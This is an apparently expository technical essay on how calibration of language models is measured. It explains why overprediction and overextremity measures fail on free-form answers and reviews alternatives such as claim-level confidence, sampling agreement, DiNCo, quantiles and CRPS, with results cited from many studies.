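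The evidence for overextremity is strong only where discrimination is poor, as in the student test. A model that can't tell which steps a student will get right should give them all nearly the same probability, so any spread in its numbers counts as overextremity. The finding therefore reflects GPT-4.1's lack of knowledge as much as its use of the probability scale.

Forecasting benchmarks on world events already have the missing data, including designated hypotheses, stated probabilities from across the whole scale and thousands of known outcomes. If their reports gave the share of questions that resolved "yes", along with the count and observed rate in each bin, readers could estimate both a and b.

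## Why the two-error measures fail on free-form answers

Unlike forecasting questions, most questions to chatbots don't specify a hypothesis. When someone asks about a little-known chemist, the model selects which claims to include in its answer, and may end with "I'm 90% sure". An evaluator can still put that 90% into the equation for a and b, but a and b measure overprediction and overextremity only under four conditions, and a free-form answer can violate each of them.

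The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* meets all four. Every judgment concerned the same hypothesis, that the cell was a blast. Participants knew that half of the cells were blasts, so 50% was the right answer for someone who could tell nothing from the image. Three specialists had agreed on the true type of every cell, and each image was a separate case.

### The model chooses what to claim

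When the evaluator chooses the hypothesis, the model only assigns it a probability. In a free-form answer, the model also chooses what to assert, and it can make an assertion more likely to be true by making it vaguer. Both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" correctly answer the question of when Barack Obama was born, as Yona (2024) points out in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, but "1961" is much easier to get right.

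Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measured how much easier it is for models to be correct when their answers are less specific. They asked four open models when well-known people were born and died, then cut the models' dates to a coarser level and graded them again. For each model, they chose the level that best balanced accuracy and information.

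| Model | Accuracy as answered | Dates cut to | Accuracy after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | Century | 87.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | Year | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | Year | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | Year | 83.3% |

Cutting the answers down to centuries gave the models no new information, but the least accurate of the four became the most accurate. If LFM2.5-1.2B had stated 85% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by 71 points on its original answers and underconfident by 2 points on the centuries.

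The mean gap, a and b don't reflect the information lost when a model gives vaguer answers. Ellinger and Groh score an answer by how far it narrows down a span of a thousand years, and on their scale a correct century scores about 18% as much as a correct full date. Discrimination doesn't reflect the loss either, because a vague model's probabilities may still separate its right answers from its wrong ones well.

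A calibration score doesn't show whether a vague answer is sensibly cautious or empty. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, trained a model to make claims less specific as the required confidence rose. The model first changed a footballer's birth date from May 8, 1994 to 1994, and then said the footballer was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Vague answers aren't always bad, since a correct year is more useful than a wrong date. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes vagueness as one strategy for making a model more factual, separate from declining to answer.

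The model's confidence also affects which claims it includes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) relabelled some of a model's reasoning steps at random. The final answers became longer when unreliable steps were labelled "reliable" and shorter when reliable steps were labelled "unreliable". With designated hypotheses, the model gives a doubtful claim a low probability, which adds a point at the low end of the curve. In a free-form answer, the model may leave that claim out. If it does, the remaining claims cluster near the top of the scale, where an evaluator can't tell the two errors apart.

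### A neutral point that moves

A designated hypothesis has one alternative, its denial. Someone with no reason to favour either side should say 50%, and the equation measures extremity as distance from that point. But with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If a question asks for a name and a thousand names are possible, a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time.

A model that picks one of the thousand names and states 40% makes a bold claim, because it raises the odds on that name from 1:999 to 2:3. But 40% is below 50%, so the equation treats it as a mild lean towards "wrong", and a correction for pure overextremity raises it. The next table shows what happens if the neutral point depends on the number of possible answers, as in Han and Budescu's version of the equation. The slope is 0.5 throughout.

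| Possible answers | Neutral point | A stated 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 25% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The fitted slope can't show which row is right, because it is the same wherever the neutral point lies. Let k be the number of possible answers, so that a blind guess has log-odds n = −ln(k − 1). Measured from n instead of from zero, the calibration equation becomes

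log-odds of the observed rate − n = a′ + b × (L − n),

where a′ = a + (1 − b) × ln(k − 1).

Moving the midpoint changes only the intercept. A model with a = 0 and b = 0.5 is purely overextreme when the evaluator measures from 50%. The same model has a′ = 3.45 when the evaluator measures from the probability of a blind guess among a thousand answers, so it is still overextreme but also underpredicts heavily. Both descriptions fit the same curve, so the division into two errors, which was the reason for fitting a and b, depends on where the evaluator puts the midpoint.

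When the evaluator lists the options, the number of options, k, is known. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which a right answer with confidence c earns log₂(kc) points and a wrong one earns log₂(k(1 − c)/(k − 1)). Both scores are zero at c = 1/k, so a model that guesses at random and states that confidence neither gains nor loses points. A right answer at 40% confidence earns 0.68 points with four options and would earn 8.6 with a thousand.

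Free-form questions have no fixed number of possible answers, k. Ellinger and Groh's span of a thousand years contains 365,000 days, 1,000 years or 10 centuries, so the chance of a lucky guess depends on how precise the model's answer is. Counting dates this way also treats them all as equally likely, but anyone who knows that a person worked for a plastics company can rule out most of them. A single test usually mixes questions with few and many possible answers, so no single midpoint suits the whole test.

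Some questions also have several right answers. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) notes that a confident model may then spread its token probabilities over many valid outputs, so a low probability for the top one doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain. Stated probabilities have a related problem, because more than one answer can deserve 100%, as the Loire and the Rhône both do when a user asks for the name of a French river. The evaluator can then no longer detect overprediction by checking whether the probabilities of competing answers add up to more than 100%, as was possible with four options and one right answer.

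### Partly right, incomplete or a matter of opinion

Suppose a chatbot describes an invented chemist in five claims: her year of birth, place of birth, university, employer and year of death. It says it is "90% sure" of the answer. The year of death is wrong and the rest is right. An evaluator can score this answer in three ways.

| What the 90% applies to | Outcome | Stated minus observed | Squared error |
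|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | False | +90 points | 0.81 |
| The share of claims that are right | 80% | +10 points | 0.01 |
| Each claim | Four true, one false | +10 points on average | 0.17 |

A hundred answers with one error each would give the same three gaps. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, identify the ambiguity behind the first two rows. "90%" may mean that the model is 90% sure the answer is entirely correct, or that it is sure the answer is 90% correct. A model could be well calibrated in one sense and badly in the other, and the number alone doesn't show which sense applies.

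The last two rows have the same gap only because there is one answer. Suppose the model also writes a 40-claim biography with 20 claims right, again stating 90%. The share of right claims, averaged across the two answers, is 65%, a gap of 25 points. Counted claim by claim, 24 of 45 are right, or 53%, and the gap grows to 37 points because the long answer has eight times the weight of the short one.

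Neither count reflects which claim was wrong. If the user had asked when the chemist died, the answer would have failed, although 80% of it is true. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that in biographies with falsified key facts, the share of correct claims was low at the start and rose as the text went on, so the important error lowered the share less in a longer answer.

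An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim, as when an accurate list of a drug's side effects omits the dangerous one. Advice is even harder to score, because whether someone should leave a job depends on what that person values, and sensible advisers disagree. A grader can rate the advice, but the average rating measures opinion, so it can't be treated as an observed rate.

Even plain factual claims often cannot be marked true or false. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked 100 biographical claims and found 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 that the evidence could not settle. The average confidence was 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones. If the evaluator drops the unsettled claims, 94% of the rest are true and the model is underconfident by about 3 points. If the evaluator counts them as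 false, the model is overconfident by about 7 points, assuming their average confidence was the same as that of the contradicted claims.

The choice can matter far more than that. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, had GPT-4o combine drafts from three other models into biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 41% of the claims, refuted 5% and left 54% undecided. The outcome rate is therefore 41% if the undecided claims count as false and 89% if they are excluded.

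### Claims that stand or fall together

Claims from the same answer are related, and a probability for each claim doesn't determine a probability for the whole answer, even though scoring each claim separately seems to restore the true-or-false hypothesis.

Suppose each of the chemist's five claims deserves exactly the 90% the model gave it. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are right is

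0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

The model is perfectly calibrated on each claim, but an evaluator who takes the 90% as the probability that the whole answer is correct will find overprediction of 31 points.

Independence is an assumption. If the model has confused two chemists with the same name, all five claims may be wrong together. If errors always occurred in all five claims at once, 90% of answers would be entirely correct. If no answer ever had more than one error, only 50% would be. A model that is perfectly calibrated on individual claims could fall anywhere in this range.

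In the study by Rahali and colleagues, answers to 59 medical questions contained 359 claims, about six per answer. Reference answers supported 89.4% of the claims but only 55.7% of the answers in full. If each claim independently had an 89.4% chance of being supported, all the claims in a six-claim answer would be supported 51% of the time. The observed 55.7% could be slightly higher because errors cluster in some answers or because answers vary in length.

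The whole-answer hypothesis becomes useless for long answers. The biographies averaged 41 claims. Even if each claim had a 90% chance of being right, only 1.3% of answers would be free of error, and in practice essentially none were fully supported. When every outcome is false, logistic regression has no finite intercept. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports the same shrinkage in a score calculated by multiplying token probabilities, which fell towards zero for every long answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

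Related claims also make a test look more precise than it is. The 125 biographies contain 5,171 claims. If the outcomes of claims in the same biography had a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent claims, and the standard error of the outcome rate would be more than twice what the usual formula gives.

The evaluator also has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. In the table, the stated 90% applies to every claim in the chemist's biography, and only the way the evaluator divides the text changes.

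| Division of the same text | Claims that are true | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Five claims | 4 of 5 | +10 points |
| Birth year and birthplace merged | 3 of 4 | +15 points |
| Everything merged into one claim | 0 of 1 | +90 points |
| "Born in Uppsala, Sweden" split into town and country | 5 of 6 | +7 points |
| True claims split until there are nine | 9 of 10 | 0 |

Every row has the same text and stated probability, but the model goes from perfectly calibrated to 90 points overconfident. A model could produce the last row on its own by padding its answers. *Core* (2024) suggests that including obvious facts about the subject, or repeating the safest ones, can raise a text's share of correct claims.

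Part of this problem arises because the model gives one confidence for several claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state a separate confidence for each claim. A model that gave every claim its correct probability would have a mean gap of zero however the evaluator divided the text, since a merged claim would get a lower probability. For a model that isn't perfectly calibrated, the division still affects the mean gap because it determines how much weight each part of the answer gets.

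### Asking only whether the answer is correct

An evaluator can avoid much of this by judging only whether each answer is correct. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe that the standard measures need only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer, and that the formulas are the same for classification and free text. Most current benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, where both inputs are available.

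The reply is right for those tasks. If evaluators agree on a grader, the mean gap is well defined, and a positive gap means that the model overpredicts "my answer is correct". They can calculate the gap without a list of alternatives or a neutral point. This overprediction matters to anyone who relies on the stated number. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense themselves limit the argument, writing that both confidence and correctness become harder to define when many different answers are valid.

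The gap also depends on the grader, even for short answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared human grading with exact matching against a list of reference answers. Human judges accepted 115 of 141 answers (82%). Exact matching accepted 67 (48%), all of which the judges also accepted. The mean gap is therefore 34 points larger with exact matching, for the same answers and stated probabilities.

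Such errors can lead an evaluator to adjust a model that needed no correction. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose among several ways of adjusting the stated probabilities. The chosen adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 when scored with those labels, but worsened it by 0.103 when scored with the human labels. On a second set of questions, the harm was only 0.017, small enough to be due to chance. Errors in the reference answers have a similar effect, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong counts as overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the correct answer, eight, was marked wrong.

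Even with a perfect grader, 50% is not a meaningful midpoint, because it is not what a model should state when it knows nothing. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, so the evaluator can still fit a and b if the stated probabilities are spread widely enough. Suppose a model states 20% for hopeless guesses, of which 2% are right, and 90% for better-informed answers, of which 75% are right. Both stated probabilities are too high, but the line through the two points has a = −1.96 and b = 1.39, which counts as underextremity. Stating 20% instead of 2% would be too cautious for a designated hypothesis, but for a free-form answer it means the model is overconfident in its guess.

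Comparisons between models are also unreliable when their answers differ in specificity or length, even if one grader marks them all. A model that answers with years will look less overconfident than a model with the same knowledge that answers with exact days. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers contain a smaller share of correct claims, mainly because the model runs out of facts it has learned. If two models have learned the same facts and both state 90% confidence, the one that writes more will have the larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

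In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five published methods for making answers more factual, and the resulting answers differed widely. With one method, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the question. Another method reduced long answers to a single word. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that produced long answers. The choice of judge and the choice of evidence source each changed the scores more than any training method did.

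The mean gap is safest for comparing versions of one model that answer the same questions at similar length and precision. If different models judge the same ready-made answers, the hypothesis is fixed again, but this tests how well a model judges text it didn't write. It may be more confident in its own paragraphs.

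## Measures that replace them for free-form answers

A free-form answer has no designated hypothesis, so an evaluator has to use something else instead, such as a claim inside the answer, a score for the whole answer, or how often the model gives the same answer again. The meaning of "overconfident" depends on this choice, and some of the resulting measures no longer involve the stated probability.

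### A probability for each claim

The most direct replacement splits the answer into claims and treats each one as a hypothesis. According to *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), a claim should be a single factual assertion that evidence can support or contradict and that a reader can understand without the rest of the answer. The model states a probability for each claim, and a checker marks the claim as supported or not. The checker needs outside evidence. The paper's definition also allows a second language model to judge claims without such evidence, but the outcome is then only that model's opinion.

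*Think Through Uncertainty* trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to work this way. The model reasons about the question, lists its claims with a probability for each, and then writes the final text from the list. An automatic checker compared the claims with retrieved evidence. The table gives the results after training, along with the Brier score the model would have had if it had given every claim the same probability, its average accuracy.

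| Test set | Claims supported | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.667 |
| Biographies | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.676 |

The training made the answers more accurate. Before it, evidence supported only 45.7% of the claims in biographies. The probabilities also separate true claims from false ones to some extent. But a constant probability would have had a better Brier score on both test sets, so the calibration error outweighs the benefit of that separation.

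An earlier attempt to train accuracy and calibration together failed. Its reward gave each claim a point for being correct plus a Brier term for the stated probability. As the model learned to make fewer false claims, this reward nearly always favored high confidence, and about 95% of the model's probabilities ended up above 0.9. The method that worked trained the two separately. It first showed the model pairs of outputs with the same claims but different probabilities, and later rewarded accuracy without letting that reward affect the probabilities.

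An evaluator can fit a and b to claim probabilities. A negative a then means that the model overpredicts how often evidence supports its claims. The fit should use the full list of claims, because the method can drop claims below a chosen confidence before it writes the final text, which removes the low end of the curve. Training also reduces the number of low-confidence claims. In its last stage, a supported claim adds 0.4 points and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported.

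A stated probability of 0.5 may also mean only that the evidence is inconclusive, because the training examples assigned about 0.5 to such claims. If the evaluator counts inconclusive claims as false, claims rated 50% will be marked true less than half the time, regardless of the model's knowledge. Because claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, the margins of error for a and b should come from resampling whole answers rather than single claims.

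### Degrees of correctness

Some answers earn partial credit, and splitting them into claims would miss what makes them good or bad. Huang and colleagues replace the single confidence with a distribution over possible scores, so a model can be 70% confident that its answer deserves 4 out of 5 and 30% confident that it deserves 5.

The model doesn't state these percentages. In one version, it rates its own answer many times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the share of ratings at each level becomes its confidence in that level. In the other, it answers the question several more times, and the similarity between the main answer and each new one takes the place of the rating. A grader, usually GPT-4 with a reference answer, supplies the actual score. The calibration measure, ECE-M, is

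ECE-M = Σ (share of answers that score s) × (ECE for the hypothesis "this answer scores s"),

summed over the levels s. The table gives averages for five models, the strongest of which was GPT-3.5. The correlation is between expected and actual scores.

| Task | ECE-M, repeated ratings | ECE-M, similarity | Correlation, ratings | Correlation, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (ASQA) | 29.0% | 18.3% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
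| Lists of names (QAMPARI) | 42.8% | 26.2% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | 31.2% | 24.9% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| News summaries (CNNDM) | 15.2% | 64.5% | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Similarity worked better for facts and very badly for summaries, perhaps because two good summaries of one article can differ a lot.

When a model states a probability for each possible score, we can measure overestimation separately from overprecision, as Moore and Healy do for quiz scores. A model that gives a 100% probability to a score of 4, but scores 3 half the time and 5 the other half, has a distribution with the right average (no overestimation) that is far too narrow (overprecision).

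ECE-M doesn't show overprediction or overextremity, because it drops the sign and ignores the distance between levels. A model that assigns 100% probability to a score of 4 gets the worst possible ECE-M, 100%, whether its answers all score 3 or all score 0. Huang and colleagues report the correlation for this reason, but a correlation doesn't show a constant bias. An evaluator should also report the difference between expected and actual scores, and the share of actual scores inside the model's 80% range.

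Later work has mostly gone back to one number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) asks the model what fraction of a task's constraints its answer satisfies, or what fraction of test cases its code passes, and compares the estimate with the actual fraction. This wording removes the ambiguity of "90% sure", and the mean gap shows whether the model's estimates are too high. But an expected score can't reveal overprecision.

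The paper also reweights each model's answers so that all the models have the same distribution of actual scores. This adjustment can reverse the order of a small and a large Qwen2.5 model. It serves the same purpose as equalising the outcome rate in a test with designated hypotheses.

Mixing the two meanings of confidence creates a separate error. *LoVeC* (2025) has a model estimate the probability that each sentence is factually correct, then compares that probability with a graded factuality score between 0 and 1. If a model knows that a sentence contains one true and one false claim, and takes the question literally, it will answer zero. The graded score might be 0.5, so the model would look underconfident.

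### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give different ones when asked again. Tian and colleagues used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns this score into a calibration measure for free text, called Sem-ECE. A model answers the same question 50 times, and a judge model groups the answers by meaning, so that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as one answer. The most common answer's share of the replies is taken as the confidence that it is right. A reference answer determines whether it is, and the ECE compares confidence with accuracy across questions.

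Measuring an answer's share in the same replies used to pick it makes the share too high. If a model gives two answers equally often, one will usually lead by chance in ten replies, and the leader's share will average 62% although its real share is 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore also test a version that picks the answer from 25 of 50 replies and measures its share in the other 25. On average, this version underestimates the real share of the model's most common answer, because the answer picked is sometimes a less common one. Its average is closer to that real share than the first method's only when the model's two leading answers are almost equally common.

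They tested five commercial models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), questions about little-known people and things (PopQA), and expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The table gives results for two of the models, with agreement measured on the separate replies.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
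| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 0.376 | 0.261 |
| PopQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 0.277 | 0.389 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |

Agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, which Wang and colleagues present as a success for Sem-ECE. Sem-ECE measures how well a model's consistency predicts its accuracy. It doesn't measure the stated probability, so a user who reads "90% sure" can't use a low Sem-ECE to judge whether that 90% is accurate.

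On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer to a question made up 83.5% of its replies on average and was right 48.2% of the time. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and its stated confidence partly reflected this. Sem-ECE alone would therefore have made the model look worse calibrated than its users would find it.

Wang and colleagues also made two choices that affect their figures for stated confidence. They counted confidence as 100% when a reply had no readable value, which makes a model that ignores the format look overconfident. They also averaged confidence over all 50 replies, even though some may have given different answers.

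The average share minus accuracy shows whether agreement is too high overall. A slope for agreement is harder to interpret, partly because developers can change how varied a model's replies are with a setting called temperature. Lowering it raises the share of the most common answer without giving the model new knowledge.

Agreement is also low when a question has several right answers and the model can produce many of them, as when it is asked to name a French river. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the answer groups above a threshold. This helps on such questions, but when only one answer is right, it would assign high confidence even if the model's answers were split between two candidates. The evaluator therefore has to know whether a question has one right answer or several.

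### Agreement on long scientific answers

The largest test of agreement on long answers is *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, which compares four confidence measures on 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models. The questions come from seven science and mathematics datasets, and average response length ranges from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. Each model answers each prompt ten times. All four measures use the same responses, so differences between their results don't come from chance variation in the responses.

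In ordinary chat models, stated confidence clustered on a few high values and had no visible relation to accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. When judging their own answers, many models gave the token "True" a probability near 1 whether or not the answer was right. A score built by multiplying token probabilities shrank towards zero. Agreement between the ten final answers was the only measure that rose with accuracy across models and question sets.

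This seems to contradict the large errors that Wang and colleagues found for agreement, but the difference probably comes from the questions. According to the benchmark paper, agreement fails when the model repeats the same mistake, the question is ambiguous, or the judge groups answers wrongly. There was no sign that any of these systematically affected the benchmark's own tasks. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, however, consist of questions that are hard for leading models, and models often repeat the same mistake on them.

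The benchmark also scores multiple-choice questions differently. It asks about each of the four options in a separate prompt, and the model reasons at length about whether that option is correct. The outcome is whether this judgment is right, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time.

This format could still be used to measure overprediction and overextremity, because "Option B is correct" is a designated hypothesis and the share of the ten runs that accept it can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. An evaluator with the raw responses could fit a and b to these shares, but the fitted values would describe the model's consistency, not its stated probabilities.

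The benchmark summarises each measure by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting all non-empty bins equally. A high correlation shows that the curve rises, but a curve with a slope of 0.3 can have a perfect correlation, so the calibration plots are better evidence. The benchmark also scores only the final answer, so a response with false steps and a correct conclusion counts as correct.

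### Rating rival answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gives to four options can add up to far more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use the same inconsistency to correct confidence in questions without listed options. In their method, DiNCo, the model answers the question and then writes several rival answers. It rates each of them in a separate prompt, because a model that sees them all together can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic. The corrected confidence is

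confidence in the answer / max(1, weighted total for the answer and its rivals).

If a model gives 60% to "born in 1980" and 60% to "born in 1990", DiNCo divides each by the total, 120%, to get 50%. If the total is below 100%, DiNCo leaves the confidence unchanged, since the model may not have generated the right answer. DiNCo then averages the result with the share of repeated answers that agree.

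The weights account for rival answers that aren't distinct alternatives. A second model checks whether two answers mean the same thing and whether a rival contradicts the main answer. A rival that doesn't contradict the main answer gets less weight. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, dividing by the total reduced the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 with the weights but raised it to 0.358 without them.

| Test | ECE, original confidence | ECE, after DiNCo |
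|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.097 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.089 |
| Claims in biographies, Qwen3-8B | 0.433 | 0.076 |
| Claims in biographies, Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 | 0.172 |

The original confidence in this table is the token probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer. A version for models that don't expose token probabilities uses the confidence the model states as a number instead. It had an ECE of 0.161 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, but its AUROC was only 0.605, so it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

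The total before division is the most useful part for an evaluator. If only one answer can be right, an average total above 100% is evidence of overprediction, as with the four options, and an evaluator can calculate it without an answer key. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test, the totals were higher on questions the model got wrong, which supports their view that a model accepts a claim more readily when it has little information about it.

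DiNCo's division can only lower a probability, so it can't correct underprediction or raise low probabilities that are too extreme. It also assumes that the model inflates an answer and its rivals by the same factor. A model with a firm misconception may give 95% to the wrong answer and almost nothing to the rest, and the division then leaves the 95% unchanged. To find out whether overextremity remains, the evaluator has to keep the probabilities of all the rivals, mark which answer is right, and draw a new curve.

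### Confidence that a list is complete

Some requests ask for every solution to a problem. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with two such tasks. In one, the model must find all the timetables that fit a school's rooms and teachers. In the other, it must find every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. A computer generates the full list of solutions for comparison. The model gives its own list and then a confidence from 0 to 100. The outcome is recall, the share of the correct solutions that the model's list contains.

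Three models that reasoned only briefly, Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, were very confident but found few solutions. Each had an ECE above 78% on the timetables. Their counterparts that reason at length had an ECE at least 18 points lower, and OpenAI's o4-mini was below 10%. Only Qwen3-8B was the same model in both conditions, so the other differences may not come from longer reasoning alone. As the number of solutions grew, the long-reasoning models became less confident while the others stayed highly confident, which is the hard–easy effect with recall in place of accuracy.

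Running a model more times doesn't always improve its calibration. Guan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 32 times in thinking mode. Combining all the timetables it found raised recall from 10% to 50% and lowered the ECE from 77% to 64%. Using only the run with the median confidence raised recall to 20%, but it also raised the ECE to 81%.

The mean gap in these tests is large enough to leave no doubt about overconfidence, but it compares a model's confidence that its list is complete with recall, the share of valid timetables it found. A model that finds 90 of 100 timetables and correctly states almost no confidence that its list is complete would be scored as severely underconfident. Recall also doesn't account for wrong entries, and only 55% of the timetables from a single run of Qwen3-8B were valid.

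The evaluator can avoid this by asking a more exact question. "This list is complete" is either true or false, so the probability the model states for it can be used in the equation for a and b, provided that some of the lists are complete. When recall is around 10%, almost no lists will be complete, and it is better to ask the model for a range for the number of solutions that exist.

### Ranges and quantiles

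When the answer is a quantity, a model can state quantiles, which are numbers that the true value falls below with a given probability, according to the model. The true value should be below the model's 10% quantile in one case out of ten and below its 90% quantile in nine out of ten. Each quantile creates a true-or-false hypothesis, "the value is below this number", whose probability the evaluator fixed in advance. The calibration equation therefore applies again, and the replies can't bunch at one probability.

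The table uses the same error sizes as Models A and B. The first error is a range that is too narrow (a = 0, b = 0.5), and the second is a forecast that is too high throughout (a = +ln 3, b = 1).

| Forecasts | Below 10% quantile | Below 50% quantile | Below 90% quantile | Between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Too narrow | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Too high | 25% | 75% | 96% | 71% |

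A positive a now means that the model forecasts quantities too high, because the hypothesis is that the value will be *below* the quantile. Both errors make the range miss the true value more often than it should, so the share of true values inside the range isn't enough to distinguish them, but the shares below each quantile are.

Most tests of language models report only the share of ranges that contain the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for ranges that should contain the answer to an estimation question 99% of the time. The ranges contained it 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), every model tested gave 95% ranges that contained the true value far less often than that, and GPT-5.2's ranges contained it 20% of the time. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider, but they did not contain the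 true value significantly more often.

Overprecision may not fully explain this, because *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also suggests that models give low figures when they are unsure how common a health condition is, which is a bias in level. Both papers used past errors to widen the ranges until they contained the true value about as often as they should. Widening can make a misplaced range include the true value, but it doesn't correct the range's position.

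### Better models with worse forecasts

A forecast with quantiles needs a score that takes all of them into account. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, y is the actual value, and the bracket is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For every possible threshold z, the integral takes the Brier score of the question "will the value be at most z?" and adds them all up. Lower is better.

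*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that this score and the ordinary Brier score can rank models in opposite orders. The study compared up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured their general capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. One test used a simulated strategy game, in which models read a report on the state of the world and forecast quantities such as a nation's treasury or territory. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality, so a negative number means more capable models did worse.

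| Forecasts | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Game, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Game, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Game, yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Steady growth, then a crash | CRPS | +0.61 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.41 |

The reversal occurs even when both scores come from the same forecasts, so different questions don't explain it. For the four game quantities that often decline, Merrill and colleagues turned the quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at one threshold. The correlation was −0.50 with the CRPS and +0.50 with the Brier score.

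For example, two forecasters might each give a 30% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, with one spreading that 30% evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 and the other between 1,000 and 20,000. If the actual number is 900, both have a Brier score of 0.09 on the question "more than 1,000?", but the part of the CRPS above 1,000 is 30 cases for the first forecaster and 570 for the second. The Brier score on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1, however absurd the forecast is beyond the threshold.

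The problem was mainly in the upper quantile. More capable models recognised faster-than-linear growth and continued it further, which raised their 90% quantile, while the 10% quantile stayed about the same. When growth stopped, the high forecasts were far off. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

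This is closer to overprediction of the quantity, but only at the upper end, so a single a and b would describe it badly. It isn't overprecision, because the ranges became wider. The CRPS doesn't show which quantiles are wrong, and a few enormous errors can dominate its average. A worse CRPS is therefore not enough to prove worse calibration; the evaluator also needs to count how often values fall below each quantile.

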